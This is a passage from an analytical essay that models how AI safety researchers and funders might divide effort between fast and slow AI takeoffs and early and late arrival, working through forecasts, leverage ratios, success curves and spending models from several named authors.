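There is little evidence about b. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview, Lifland called the rate at which AI improves at research taste the most important parameter for a fast explosion, and said that hardly anyone had studied it publicly. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had an unpublished evaluation to draw on, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* Lifland raised one estimate of that rate from 2.1 to 2.3. A better algorithm helps only after somebody trains a model with it, and the update added this previously omitted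 delay, which reduced the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs. The correction illustrates Kokotajlo's claim in December that arguments about how to model a takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about the parameters.

Some of the remaining adjustments are openly made by hand. The model in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lacks automated chip production. To allow for it, Brendan Halstead capped the time from automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts, drawing the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. A quarter of the simulations must therefore finish within two years, whatever the rest of the model does. If "fast" meant under two years, that choice alone would put p at 25% or more, and the fast side's share at 50 units or more. Halstead also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unforeseen bottlenecks.

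*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* has a similar problem with the limits of software progress. It assumes that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI automates AI research, draws its inputs at random from ranges like this one, and counts how often an explosion of each size results. One author later conceded in a comment that the range for the limits should probably be much wider, with more probability on really dramatic explosions. Widening the ranges won't satisfy everyone, since Naam makes the opposing case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a sceptical essay from September 2026.

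New evidence about timelines may also change p, though people disagree about the direction. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such an acceleration at under 4%. They moved their predicted arrival dates much earlier in response.

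In the December model, early arrival and fast takeoff are correlated. Among simulations in which superhuman coding arrives in 2027, b is below 0.7 in 35%, twice the proportion among all simulations. Setting p to 35% instead of the overall proportion would raise the fast side's share from 38 to 62 units. Kokotajlo wasn't convinced that the correlation was real. A later takeoff might be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then. On that view, the November evidence could even be a reason to lower p.

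### How much the split moves

With logarithmic returns and L at 3, the best share for the fast takeoff is 3p/(1 + 2p).

| p | Odds of a fast takeoff | Units for the fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 14 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 25 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 43 |
| 35% | 7 to 13 | 62 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 75 |
| 70% | 7 to 3 | 88 |

Taken at face value, the debate's headline figures, Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50%, differ by 32 units. A field that planned for 20% when the right figure was 50% would suffer a substantial but not ruinous loss, equivalent to choosing the right split but wasting 19% of its budget.

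A given ratio between two people's odds changes the share less when both are nearly certain that a fast takeoff will happen, or that it won't. Doubling the odds from 1 to 3 (p = 25%) to 2 to 3 (p = 40%) moves the share from 50 to 67 units. Doubling them from 1 to 99 moves it only from 3 to 6, and from 9 to 1 only from 96 to 98. The share, written as a fraction s, changes at a rate of s(1 − s) per unit of log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). This rate is highest when the split is even, which happens at p = 25% because L is 3. If L were 1, it would happen at p = 50%.

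Two people who put p at 1% and 4% therefore have about the same ratio between their odds as Erdil and Kokotajlo, but they disagree over only 8 units. If the field plans for 1% when 4% is right, the loss is equivalent to about 7% of the budget. The change would still be big for the few people working on the fast takeoff, whose resources would nearly quadruple.

In percentage points, the split changes most over the first few points above zero, by nearly 3 units per point, and least over the last few below 100. But going from 1% to 4% is a large change of opinion, even though it is only three points. Log-odds therefore seem the better scale for comparing disputes of this kind, as long as nobody concludes that the difference between 0% and 3% is trivial.

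A funder who finds 20% and 50% equally credible should use 35% and give the fast side 62 units. The expected value in the formula is linear in p, so only the average of p matters when L is known. Averaging the two recommended splits instead gives 59 units, which is slightly too low.

### Where to draw the line

The split that follows from Lifland's December forecast depends heavily on how "fast" is defined. If it means under a year, the probability of a fast takeoff (p) is 30% and the fast side gets 56 units, while a cutoff of three years raises p to 60% and the fast side's share to 82 units. Lifland's median in the AXRP interview was two years, so a two-year cutoff would make p 50% and give the fast side 75 units.

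L should change when the cutoff for a fast takeoff moves, because a category that includes two-year takeoffs has a different average leverage from one that contains only very short ones. But even with L corrected, the recommended split still depends on the cutoff. Suppose leverage is 3 for takeoffs under a year, 2 for those lasting one to three years and 1 for anything longer. Multiplying by Lifland's probabilities (30%, 30% and 40%) gives weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so a field with three separate programmes should divide its effort 47%, 32% and 21%. If the field has only two programmes, the fast one gets 47% when takeoffs of one to three years count as slow and 79% when they count as fast.

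The 32 units in the middle need to be assigned to specific kinds of work. An 18-month takeoff, like the one in Gan's example, might leave time for new regulation but not for training a new generation of safety researchers, so it would count as slow for regulation and fast for training. I would set the cutoff between slow and fast where the useful work changes, even if it differs by kind of work, before asking forecasters for p.

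The starting and finishing points matter as much as the cut-off. Suppose it takes nine months to get from an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and another eight to reach superintelligence. The takeoff lasts 17 months by AI Futures Project's measure, but eight if measured from when AI can do all AI research. So Lifland's 30% probability of a takeoff in under a year is probably too low for the running example, which counts takeoff from a later point. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord allowed takeoff to finish either when AI is far beyond humans in almost all areas or when it does almost all economically productive work. The second could come much later than the first if robots and factories take years to build.

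Subtracting one median date from another can also give a misleading estimate of takeoff length. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's median dates were about 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for AI better than top experts, but Lifland's median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

Possible long delays can make the difference between two median dates much larger than the median time between them. Suppose each of two successive steps independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. Each step has a median of one year, but there is only a 36% chance that both are short, so the median date for finishing both is year 11. Subtracting the first step's median date, year 1, would suggest that the second step takes ten years, when it will probably take one.

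### When effort changes p

The August update says its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A field deciding where to put its effort needs a p that also accounts for political decisions. If the technical forecast is 40%, and there is a 25% chance that governments or companies slow things down enough to turn a fast takeoff into a slow one, p falls to 30% and the fast side's share drops from 67 to 56 units. The December forecasts are harder to correct because the forecasters admit that they hadn't thought much about this assumption, and that some of them assumed no slowdown while their supplementary materials implied otherwise.

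The field might also be able to make such a slowdown more likely, in which case p depends partly on what the field does. Suppose success is 30% likely in a fast takeoff and 60% likely in a slow one. At p = 20%, the overall chance of success is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 60% = 54%

Lowering p, the probability of a fast takeoff, from 20% to 18% raises the overall chance of success from 54% to 54.6%. Raising the chance of success in a fast takeoff from 30% to 32% raises it only to 54.4%. An allocation model that holds p fixed leaves out efforts to lower p, even though the 2-point change in p does more good here.

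Lowering p by one percentage point raises the overall chance of success by 0.3 points, because the chance of success is 30 points higher in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Raising the chance of success in a fast takeoff by one point raises the overall chance by p of a point, so lowering p helps more, point for point, only while p is below 30%. At p = 50%, lowering p by 2 points would add 0.6 points, while 2 extra points of success in a fast takeoff would add 1.0. At p = 20%, 2 extra points of success in a slow takeoff would add 1.6, more than either of the other two changes. The best choice ultimately depends on how many points a unit of effort can gain, and changing the speed of a global industry enough to lower p by 2 points may be much harder than improving a safety technique.

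Attempts to lower p can also backfire. If an effort has a two-thirds chance of lowering p by 2 points and a one-third chance of raising it by 2, the expected gain falls from 0.6 points to 0.2, half of what the technical work would achieve. Lowering p to 18% would also change the split slightly, and the fast side should then get 40 units instead of 43.

A later takeoff isn't necessarily slower, either. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano wants the labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If chip factories kept running during such a pause, and Kokotajlo is right about accumulated computing power, the eventual takeoff could be faster. If that raised p by 5 points, it would lower the chance of success in the example above by 1.5 points, and the pause would be worthwhile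 only if the extra time for safety work and security raised that chance by more.

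## How much a unit of work achieves in each scenario

Three published models estimate how much a unit of work achieves if AI arrives early and if it arrives late. They don't compare fast and slow takeoffs, but the same method can be used for that because the calculation doesn't depend on dates. It uses a set of scenarios, a weight for each, and the good that a unit of today's work would do in each. That good depends heavily on how much work other people will have done by the time it matters, and they will have less time to do it if takeoff is fast, just as they would if AI arrived early.

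The two comparisons also overlap. Forethought expects later takeoffs to be slower, partly because AI will probably automate software improvement before the slower work of designing and making chips. And if each improvement in AI is hard to make, AI will arrive later and take off more slowly.

The numbers for early and late AI apply less well to fast and slow takeoffs, because a fast takeoff at a given date removes only a few years of work, while an early arrival removes decades of preparation. Suppose the invented field spends 50 units preparing for each kind of takeoff, and the world does 25 units of safety work a year once a takeoff begins. A six-month takeoff then gets 62.5 units in total and a four-year one gets 150, or 2.4 times as much. If AI systems do most of the research and the rate is 250 units a year, the totals are 175 and 1,050, a ratio of 6. With a 20% chance of a fast takeoff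 and no other difference between the two, the next unit should go to the fast one if the ratio is above 4, which is true only in the second example. The answer may therefore depend on how much safety research AI does during the takeoff, which estimates for early and late AI don't directly measure.

### How much work others will do

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model compares an extra unit of work on early AI (within 20 years) with one on late AI (20 to 70 years away):

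value ratio = probability ratio × relevance ratio × resource ratio

The probability and relevance ratios divide the value for early AI by the value for late AI. The resource ratio divides late by early because the next unit of work does less good where more work will be done. With logarithmic returns, if late AI will get ten times as much work as early AI, the next unit does a tenth as much good there.

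Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave median answers of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3 in favour of early AI. These answers are now out of date, since "early" meant before about 2035 and the ratio of 0.22 implies an 18% chance of early AI, assuming AI arrived within the 70 years. They still show how much such a conclusion can depend on a single input.

This direct-value model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model instead assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially because existing work attracts more. If someone raises the total work ever done on a problem by 1%, the total will still be 1% higher than it would otherwise have been when AI arrives, whenever that is. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whatever the total, and it takes the least work on the problem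 that has had the least work so far. The formula becomes the probability ratio times the ratio of past work on late AI to past work on early AI. The median answer for the ratio of past work was 3, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours late AI.

The table varies one input at a time over the range of answers and keeps the others at their medians. A result above 1 favours early AI.

| Model | Input varied | Range of answers | Resulting value ratio |
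|---|---|---|---|
| Direct value | Probability ratio | 0.17 to 1.7 | 2.6 to 26 |
| Direct value | Relevance ratio | 0.5 to 3 | 1.1 to 6.6 |
| Direct value | Resource ratio | 1.4 to 30 | 0.46 to 9.9 |
| Growth | Probability ratio | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.51 to 5.1 |
| Growth | Past-work ratio | 1 to 10 | 0.22 to 2.2 |

In the direct-value model, only the resource ratio can reverse the conclusion by itself. Its break-even value is about 3, and four of the five answers were above that. The probability of early AI, which people argue about most, could have been a third of the median estimate without changing the conclusion. In the growth model, either input can reverse the conclusion.

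Combining extreme answers in the direct-value model gives a much wider range, about 0.12 to 153, but reaching either end requires every answer to be extreme in the same direction. With the probability ratio at its median, pairing each of the five relevance answers with each of the five resource answers gives 25 pairs, 19 of which favour early AI. Someone who trusted the direct-value model could reasonably have leaned towards early AI, but the case for it was far from certain.

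Using the median also ignores a complication that Cotton-Barratt mentions but doesn't work through. An extra unit's value is inversely proportional to the total work, so its expected value depends on the average of one over that total. Cases in which late AI gets little work therefore count heavily. Suppose early AI will certainly get 1 unit and late AI is equally likely to get 1.4, 5, 10, 20 or 30 units, the five answers to the resource question. The correct ratio of late to early work is then about 4.6, not the median of 10, and the advantage of early AI falls from 3.3 to 1.5. If the uncertainty is all about the work on early AI instead, the correct ratio is the ordinary average, 13.3, and the advantage rises to 4.4. The late total seems harder to guess, so the advantage is probably closer to 1.5 than to 4.4.

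Later work by other people also changes the split in the invented field. Suppose that after the field allocates its 100 units, others will do 20 units of work on the fast takeoff and some multiple of that on the slow one. At p = 20%, with leverage otherwise equal, a fifth of all the work, present and future, should go to the fast takeoff. If the multiple is 10, the total is 100 + 20 + 200 = 320 units, so the fast takeoff should get 64. Others will supply 20 of those, leaving 44 for the field.

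| Later work on the slow takeoff, as a multiple of later work on the fast one | Units the field should give the fast takeoff |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10 |
| 5 | 24 |
| 10 | 44 |
| 20 | 84 |
| 30 | 100 |

So a dispute about other people's future effort can move the split by 90 units, even if everyone agrees on the probability. The effect is smaller if that effort is small compared with the field's own.

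Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. That range, from 0.66 to 3.3, includes 1, so it doesn't settle which scenario should get the next unit of work. But it suggests that neither scenario was worth hundreds of times as much as the other, so an unusually good project for one would often beat a typical project for the other. The growth model also implies that work on late AI should aim mainly to attract more people and money. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the field was neglecting early AI, partly because few people want to spend 20 years on something that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

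The probability ratio is the most out of date. If early and late arrival are equally likely, the other medians give early AI a 15-fold advantage in the direct-value model and a 3-fold advantage in the growth model, so the two models no longer disagree. In the growth model, a 25% chance of early AI is enough for it to match late AI. But the past-work ratio is out of date too. If past work on early AI now exceeds past work on late AI, that ratio is below 1, and the growth model would favour late AI at even odds.

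### When the important decisions happen

A single cutoff between early and late leaves a lot out. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) argues that debates between "short" and "long" timelines are inadequate for planning and recommends a broad probability distribution over arrival dates. *Timelines to what?* (Levin, 2026) also recommends a distribution, but over when people will make the most important decisions about AI rather than when AI will reach some capability.

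Trevor Levin, a program officer for AI policy at Coefficient Giving, proposed the DIAL (Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage) distribution in June 2026. Some important decisions will come before AI reaches the usual milestones and some after, so an arrival date isn't a deadline for all of them. Levin multiplies the share of important decisions in each period by the leverage of work aimed at that period, then rescales the results to total 100%.

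The starting weights come from a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who endorsed something like 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. Levin gives work aimed at the years before 2029 three times the leverage of work aimed at 2029–2036, and gives work aimed at later years a third of the 2029–2036 leverage. Multiplying each weight by its leverage gives 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, or 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% of the total.

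The evidence for the multipliers is weak. They come from median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and Levin says they may be "totally wrong". The table shows the results if the multipliers are less extreme or reversed.

| Multiplier before 2029, in 2029–2036, after 2036 | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
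| 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 3, 1, 1/3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 2, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| 1/3, 1, 3 | 3% | 15% | 12% | 71% |

Reducing Levin's multipliers to 2 and 1/2 takes 12 percentage points from the period before 2029, which still gets the largest share. Inverting them takes 41 points from that period and leaves it with almost nothing. The two middle periods are much less sensitive, together getting 43% of the total with Levin's multipliers and 26% with the inverted ones.

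The direction of the multipliers therefore matters more than their exact size, and there are arguments for both directions. According to Levin's summary, Greenblatt favours early periods because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and because people can aim their work better when they know which companies, methods and politicians are likely to be involved. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may believe most of the danger lies in unusually early arrivals.

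Delaney also lists reasons to favour later periods. Many people in AI safety are junior and will have more influence in ten years. Some international agreements need a long series of steps, and the current US administration may be unusually hard to persuade. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may also conclude that it can be avoided only if AI arrives late, though this argument depends on the success curve. Delaney finds the case for early periods slightly stronger and suggests planning for an arrival date at about the 30th percentile. This preference for early periods is much weaker than the one implied by Levin's multipliers, which differ by a factor of nine between the earliest and latest periods.

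A career choice can be less sensitive to the multipliers than the split is. Levin's example is a two-year master's degree that would take up 2027 and 2028 and make someone 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of work equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness. With Greenblatt's weights and no multipliers, skipping the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and taking it scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. A multiplier of 3 on the first period raises the score for skipping it to 90, so the person should start work now.

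The break-even multiplier is only 1.2, so someone who puts the multiplier at 2 and someone who puts it at 3 should make the same choice, even though their best splits differ. Someone who thinks early work has no extra leverage should take the degree, though by a narrow margin. The leverage of work after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, because the example assumes the degree makes no difference by then.

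DIAL percentages are harder to use as a split for a whole field. If returns are logarithmic, the field should divide effort in proportion to weight times leverage, but only if the leverage figures assume equal effort in every period. Levin's multipliers don't, because they already account for fewer people having worked on AI by 2028 than by 2040. Treating 44% as the share of present work that should target the years before 2029 therefore applies the rule to figures that don't meet its condition. If the field has already moved towards early scenarios, those scenarios are less neglected, and the next unit of work on them achieves less than a multiplier of 3 suggests. Levin isn't sure that the field's current distribution is far from the DIAL percentages.

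### How much success is worth

Forethought's January 2026 note, by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, makes the value of the future part of leverage. Its newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the gain from an action in a given scenario as

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding a takeover, and K is the value of the future if there isn't one, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable. If P is 50% and K is 0.21, raising P by 2 percentage points adds 0.0042 to the expected value, P × K, while raising K by 0.01 adds 0.005.

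Work to prevent takeover is worth more where the future would otherwise be good, and work to improve the future in other ways is worth more where humanity is likely to keep control. MacAskill and Taylor think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives late, so they tentatively recommend that people doing the second kind of work focus on scenarios where it arrives around 2045. They see arrival between 2027 and 2035 as the better target for preventing takeover. A field that does both kinds of work may need a separate leverage ratio for each.

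To estimate K, each of them multiplied four probabilities: that a tiny group doesn't seize nearly all power, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough people with good values have influence, and that those people's values survive reflection and bargaining. The dates below are when AI fully automates AI research.

| | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| K for 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| K for 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
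| K for 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |
| 2035 relative to 2027 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| 2035 relative to 2045 | 1.93 | 1.58 |

(Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which would lower the 1.93 to roughly 1.75 but leave the order unchanged.)

By these ratios, to justify focusing on 2027 over 2035, someone would have to reduce takeover risk by 29% more in the 2027 case on Taylor's estimates, or 54% more on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case and 1.4 points in the 2027 case should choose 2027 on Taylor's estimates and 2035 on MacAskill's. If they could cut it by only 1.2 points in the 2027 case, both sets of estimates would favor 2035, and at 1.6 points both would favor 2027. These thresholds assume the two dates are equally likely, and a large difference in probability could easily outweigh them.

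Taylor's and MacAskill's values for 2027 differ almost fivefold, but most of that gap cancels out of the thresholds, which differ by only about a fifth. If the invented field's L of 3 leaves out the value of the future, and a fast takeoff lowers that value as much as a 2027 arrival does, L falls to 2.3 with Taylor's estimates and 1.9 with MacAskill's. At p = 20%, the fast side's share then falls from 43 units to 37 or 33. The choice between their estimates therefore changes the split by only 4 units, less than the correction itself does.

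This works only if each person estimates every scenario. Combining Taylor's value for 2027 with MacAskill's for 2035 would give the fast side 70 units, and the opposite combination would give it 11. A funder who trusts both equally should average their values for each date before dividing. That gives a threshold of 1.33, closer to Taylor's because more is at stake if Taylor is right.

The closeness of the thresholds doesn't make them reliable. Almost all of 2035's advantage comes from the last two probabilities, about values and reflection. If those stayed at their 2027 levels, the thresholds would be only 1.04 for Taylor and 1.06 for MacAskill. MacAskill is especially unsure about reflection, and both admit they might have ordered the scenarios differently on another day. They had expected later arrivals to look better and were surprised by how much China's growing influence counted against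 later arrivals.

China's effect on the thresholds is another reason not to apply them directly to takeoff speed. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage at 10% for 2027, 30% for 2035 and 50% for 2045, and thinks extreme concentration of power is about 50% likely if it does. The risk of a coup if the United States leads falls from 22% in 2027 to 10% in 2035, partly because a slower takeoff makes a coup harder. A slow takeoff in 2027 would bring some of that protection without giving China eight more years to catch up. Keeping China's chance at 10% but using the 2035 coup risk raises Taylor's threshold from about 1.3 to 1.4. Some of the drop in coup risk comes from better preparation, so 1.4 may be too high for a slower takeoff alone.

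Leverage also depends on what a person can contribute. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced people who can start now are more likely than funders to exceed the thresholds, partly because an early arrival leaves no time to train more of them. A slower takeoff might let funders pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers without the delays of recruiting people.

The field's growth also affects workers and donors differently. The effective altruism movement, which has close ties to AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If AI safety grew at that rate, it would be 2 to 6 times larger after eight years. With logarithmic returns, a year of the same work might then achieve only a sixth as much. Money invested at 7% a year would grow 1.7-fold in that time, so its effect would fall by a factor of at most 3.5. If the money grew as fast as the field, its effect wouldn't fall at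 all. A neglect multiplier measured for workers is therefore too high for donors whose savings grow.

### Work that helps in more than one scenario

The calculations so far mostly treat preparation for one scenario as useless in the other. In practice, much of the work carries over, and people often cite this as a reason to concentrate on short timelines. If AI comes later than expected, the same researchers can turn to other problems. Delaney similarly argues that switching from short-timeline plans to long-timeline ones is easier than the reverse, because a late arrival leaves time to make new plans.

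The counterargument is that some work aimed at long timelines has to start early. Delaney gives community building as an example, since nobody can rush it at the end. Forethought mentions outreach to students, support for politicians early in their careers and a stronger AI safety field in China. If the field postponed all of these until it was sure AI would come late, it would lose years it couldn't recover.

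Research meant for long timelines can also help if timelines are short. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even an unfinished research programme could guide the AI systems that later take over alignment research. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. Highly theoretical work, such as research on the foundations of agency, could therefore be useful even if humans would have needed decades to complete it.

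One commenter on Nesov's post thought that short timelines would still make such research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on existing systems or on policy, and because a flawed programme could lead the AI astray. Another pointed out that AI systems will pursue a research direction only if whoever controls them chooses it. John Wentworth replied that independent researchers could direct publicly available models themselves, but others doubted that these researchers would have enough computing power. During a fast takeoff, companies might keep most computing power, and their best models, for their own research.

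The formula can include this overlap. Let a be the fraction of fast-takeoff work that still counts if the takeoff is slow, and b the fraction of slow-takeoff work that counts if it is fast. The value of the field's effort is then

p × L × ln(F + bS) + (1 − p) × ln(S + aF)

When b is zero, the best share for the fast takeoff is the original share divided by (1 − a), capped at 100. At p = 20% and L = 3, the original share is 43 units. It rises to 57 if a is a quarter and to 86 if a is a half. The case for focusing on short timelines is strongest here, because the field can prepare for the fast takeoff while hardly neglecting the slow one.

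If slow-takeoff work carries over instead, the split shifts toward it. A commenter's tenfold discount corresponds to b = 0.1, which lowers the fast side's share only from 43 units to 37. At b = 0.5, that share falls to zero, because slow-takeoff work prepares the field well enough for both scenarios. Disagreement about how much work carries over can therefore change the split more than disagreement about whether the probability is 20% or 50%.

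However, overlap usually makes mistakes less harmful. The last column below shows the loss when a field plans for p = 20% but the right figure is 50%, expressed as the share of the budget that would have to be wasted to lose as much.

| Work that carries over | Best fast share at p = 20% | Best fast share at p = 50% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 75 | 19% |
| Half, from fast to slow only | 86 | 100 | 8% |
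| Half, from slow to fast only | 0 | 50 | 12% |
| Half, in both directions | 29 | 100 | 18% |
| 80%, in both directions | 0 | 100 | 11% |

With 80% overlap in both directions, the recommended share of effort for the fast takeoff goes from 0% to 100%. The loss is still only a little over half as large as with no overlap, where the split changes less. The best split becomes more extreme because the field no longer needs separate work on each scenario to have some protection in both. At 90% overlap, the loss from the same reversal is only about 5% of the budget. When overlap is this high, even a large disagreement about the split can make little difference to what the field would achieve.

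A field can also look for projects that help in both scenarios, as well as specialised ones. At the best split, one more unit of specialised work adds the same value whichever scenario it targets. A project that counts as 0.6 of a unit in each scenario therefore adds as much value as 1.2 units of specialised work. Whatever p and L are, a project adds more at that split than a unit of specialised work if its two fractions add up to more than 1.

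Disputes about p matter again if the field isn't at its best split. If it has split its effort for a 20% chance of a fast takeoff and the right figure is 50%, another unit of fast-takeoff work is worth four times as much as one of slow-takeoff work. A project that helps equally in both scenarios must contribute more than 0.8 units in each to beat one unit aimed only at the fast takeoff.

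## The chance that alignment succeeds

Someone who gives alignment a 10% chance of success and someone who gives it a 90% chance can value the next unit of safety work equally, because its value depends on how much it raises that chance. This increase is the slope of the success curve, which plots the probability that AI development goes safely against total effort. Modellers usually draw the curve as an S, so additional effort does the most good on the steep middle part, where neither success nor failure is nearly certain.

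### How optimism moves the split

The usual S-shaped curve is the logistic, on which each step of effort changes the log-odds of success by the same amount. If s is the chance of success, the gain from a small step is proportional to

s × (1 − s)

If s is the chance that alignment succeeds, s(1 − s) is 0.25 when s is 50%, 0.09 when s is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when s is 1% or 99%. A step that would raise a 50% chance to 52.5% would raise a 10% chance only to about 10.9%.

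Suppose that in the invented field a fast takeoff has a 20% chance, each doubling of effort moves the log-odds of success equally in both scenarios, and nothing else about leverage differs. L is then the ratio of the two slopes. A pessimist puts the chance of success at 10% in a fast takeoff and 60% in a slow one, so L is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375, and the fast side should get about 9 of the 100 units. An optimist puts the chances at 40% and 90%, so L is 2.67 and the fast side should get 40 units.

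The pessimist and the optimist agree on the probability of a fast takeoff, and both think a slow takeoff multiplies the odds of success by 13.5. They differ only in how optimistic they are overall. The pessimist works on the slow takeoff because the fast one seems nearly hopeless, while the optimist thinks the slow one will probably go well anyway and so works on the fast one.

| Chance of success, fast / slow | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
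|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 60% | 4% | 9% | 27% |
| 25% / 75% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 40% / 90% | 23% | 40% | 73% |

At p = 20%, the optimist gives the fast takeoff 31 more units than the pessimist does. That gap is about as large as the change in the optimist's split if p rose to 50%, and larger than the change in the pessimist's. If other parts of leverage still favoured the fast takeoff threefold, the pessimist would give it 22 units at p = 20% and the optimist 67, widening the gap. A funder who finds both views equally credible should average their slopes. The average is 0.165 in each scenario, so the fast takeoff would get 20 units.

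All these shares are local approximations because they hold the slopes fixed at the stated chances. Moving 40 units from one side to the other would change the chances and therefore the slopes. For a fuller calculation, suppose the stated chances apply when each side has 50 units, and the odds of success rise in proportion to effort. The pessimist should then give the fast takeoff nothing, and the optimist should give it 42 units. If the field follows the optimist and the pessimist is right, the overall chance of success is about 53% instead of 60%. If the field follows the pessimist and the optimist is right, it is 76% instead of 80%.

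A figure like 60% can also leave out how steep the curve is. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) compares two city councils, each with an even chance of passing a bill. One council's members are undecided, while the other's will follow a mayor who has already decided, though outsiders don't know which way. Lobbying the first council is worth much more. On the logistic curve, the expected slope is m(1 − m) − v, where m and v are the mean and variance of someone's beliefs about the true chance.

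The pessimist's 60% chance of success in a slow takeoff might be an average of two possibilities, a two-thirds chance that success is 85% likely and a one-third chance that it is 10% likely. In that case, the expected slope falls from 0.24 to 0.115, and the fast side's share rises from 9 units to 16. Forethought applied this correction to the chance that a surviving civilisation reaches a very good future, which cut the expected gain from work by about 60%. Forethought expects a smaller cut for survival itself, because people have learned something about the odds from events such as nuclear near misses. The formula assumes that effort shifts the log-odds as much in nearly hopeless cases as in open ones, which could easily be false.

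### Hard problems and neglected problems

The reader who asked about optimism under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2014 post was picturing an S-shaped curve. The respondent found this plausible if the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so that each step to the right multiplies total effort instead of adding to it. An S on an ordinary axis, the respondent thought, would require a very good understanding of the problem and justified confidence in that understanding. The respondent added that on a logarithmic axis, an extra unit of work probably achieves more towards the left of the curve than in the middle.

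Each doubling of effort takes twice as much effort as the last, as with logarithmic returns, so the gain per unit is s(1 − s) divided by the effort so far, where s is the chance of success. The table shows the value of the next unit of effort as work on a single problem accumulates, relative to its value at a 50% chance of success. The last column assumes that doubling the effort doubles the odds of success.

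| Chance of success so far | Each unit adds the same log-odds | Each doubling adds the same log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Which column is closer depends on how confident people are about the difficulty. If their 80% range for the effort required spans a factor of 81 or more, roughly two orders of magnitude, each unit of effort is worth less than the one before. If the range spans a factor of 9, the next unit is worth most when the chance of success has reached 25%. With a factor of 3, that point comes at 37.5%, which is close to the ordinary S-curve.

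This objection doesn't justify working on every problem with a low chance of success, though. The chance can be low because the problem is hard or because few people have worked on it, and only the second makes the next unit of work valuable. The pessimist gives alignment a 10% chance of success in a fast takeoff and 60% in a slow one, and we assume again that doubling the effort doubles the odds. If the fast-takeoff problem is 13.5 times harder and both problems will get equal work, the next unit achieves 0.375 times as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. If the problems are equally hard but the slow one will get 13.5 times as much work, the next unit achieves five times as much in the fast takeoff. At p = 20%, it has to achieve four times as much there to justify working on the fast takeoff, so the recommendation is the slow takeoff in the first case and the fast one in the second,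 even though every probability is the same.

Predicting that a fast takeoff would probably end badly therefore doesn't settle whether to work on it. The pessimist should put the next unit of work there only if the slow takeoff will attract more than about 11 times as much work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's "hundreds of times" would be far above that ratio, but most of the Future of Humanity Institute researchers' answers to the similar question about early and late AI would not be above it.

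### A spending model with a success curve

Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model of a single funder's spending includes a success curve. It tracks the funder's money, research and influence over AI developers. Money grows with interest and shrinks with spending. Research, which includes technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models that the funder controls, loses about 3% of its value a year as AI changes. Influence loses half its value in under three years, and its price rises as others compete for it. Under the model's inputs, a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015 and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

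Research (R) and influence (I) combine into preparedness:

x = (g × R^r + (1 − g) × I^r)^(1/r)

Here g is the weight on research, and r sets how easily one stock replaces the other. At r = 1 the stocks are perfect substitutes. When r is far below zero, the scarcer one limits preparedness. The default is 0.3, because Cook thought that alignment was mainly a technical problem but that solving it in practice required influencing developers.

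If AGI arrives when preparedness is x, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−l × (x − x₀)))

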